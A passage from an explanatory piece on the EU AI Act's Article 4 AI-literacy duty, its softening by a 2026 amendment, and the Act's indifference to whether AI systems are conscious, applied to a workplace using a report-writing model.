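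Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and isn't limited to high-risk systems, so it covers the pump office even though the report-writing model probably isn't high-risk. The July amendment also weakened Article 4. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, shows that companies previously had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The EU explains in the amendment that the stricter duty didn't suit every kind of company and particularly burdened smaller ones.

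Neither article addresses whether machines think, feel or understand. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Its definition of an AI system refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" and to inferring outputs from inputs, but doesn't require the system to want anything. Reviewers can meet the Act's expectations whether or not they think the model is conscious, provided that they know what it gets wrong and can overrule it.
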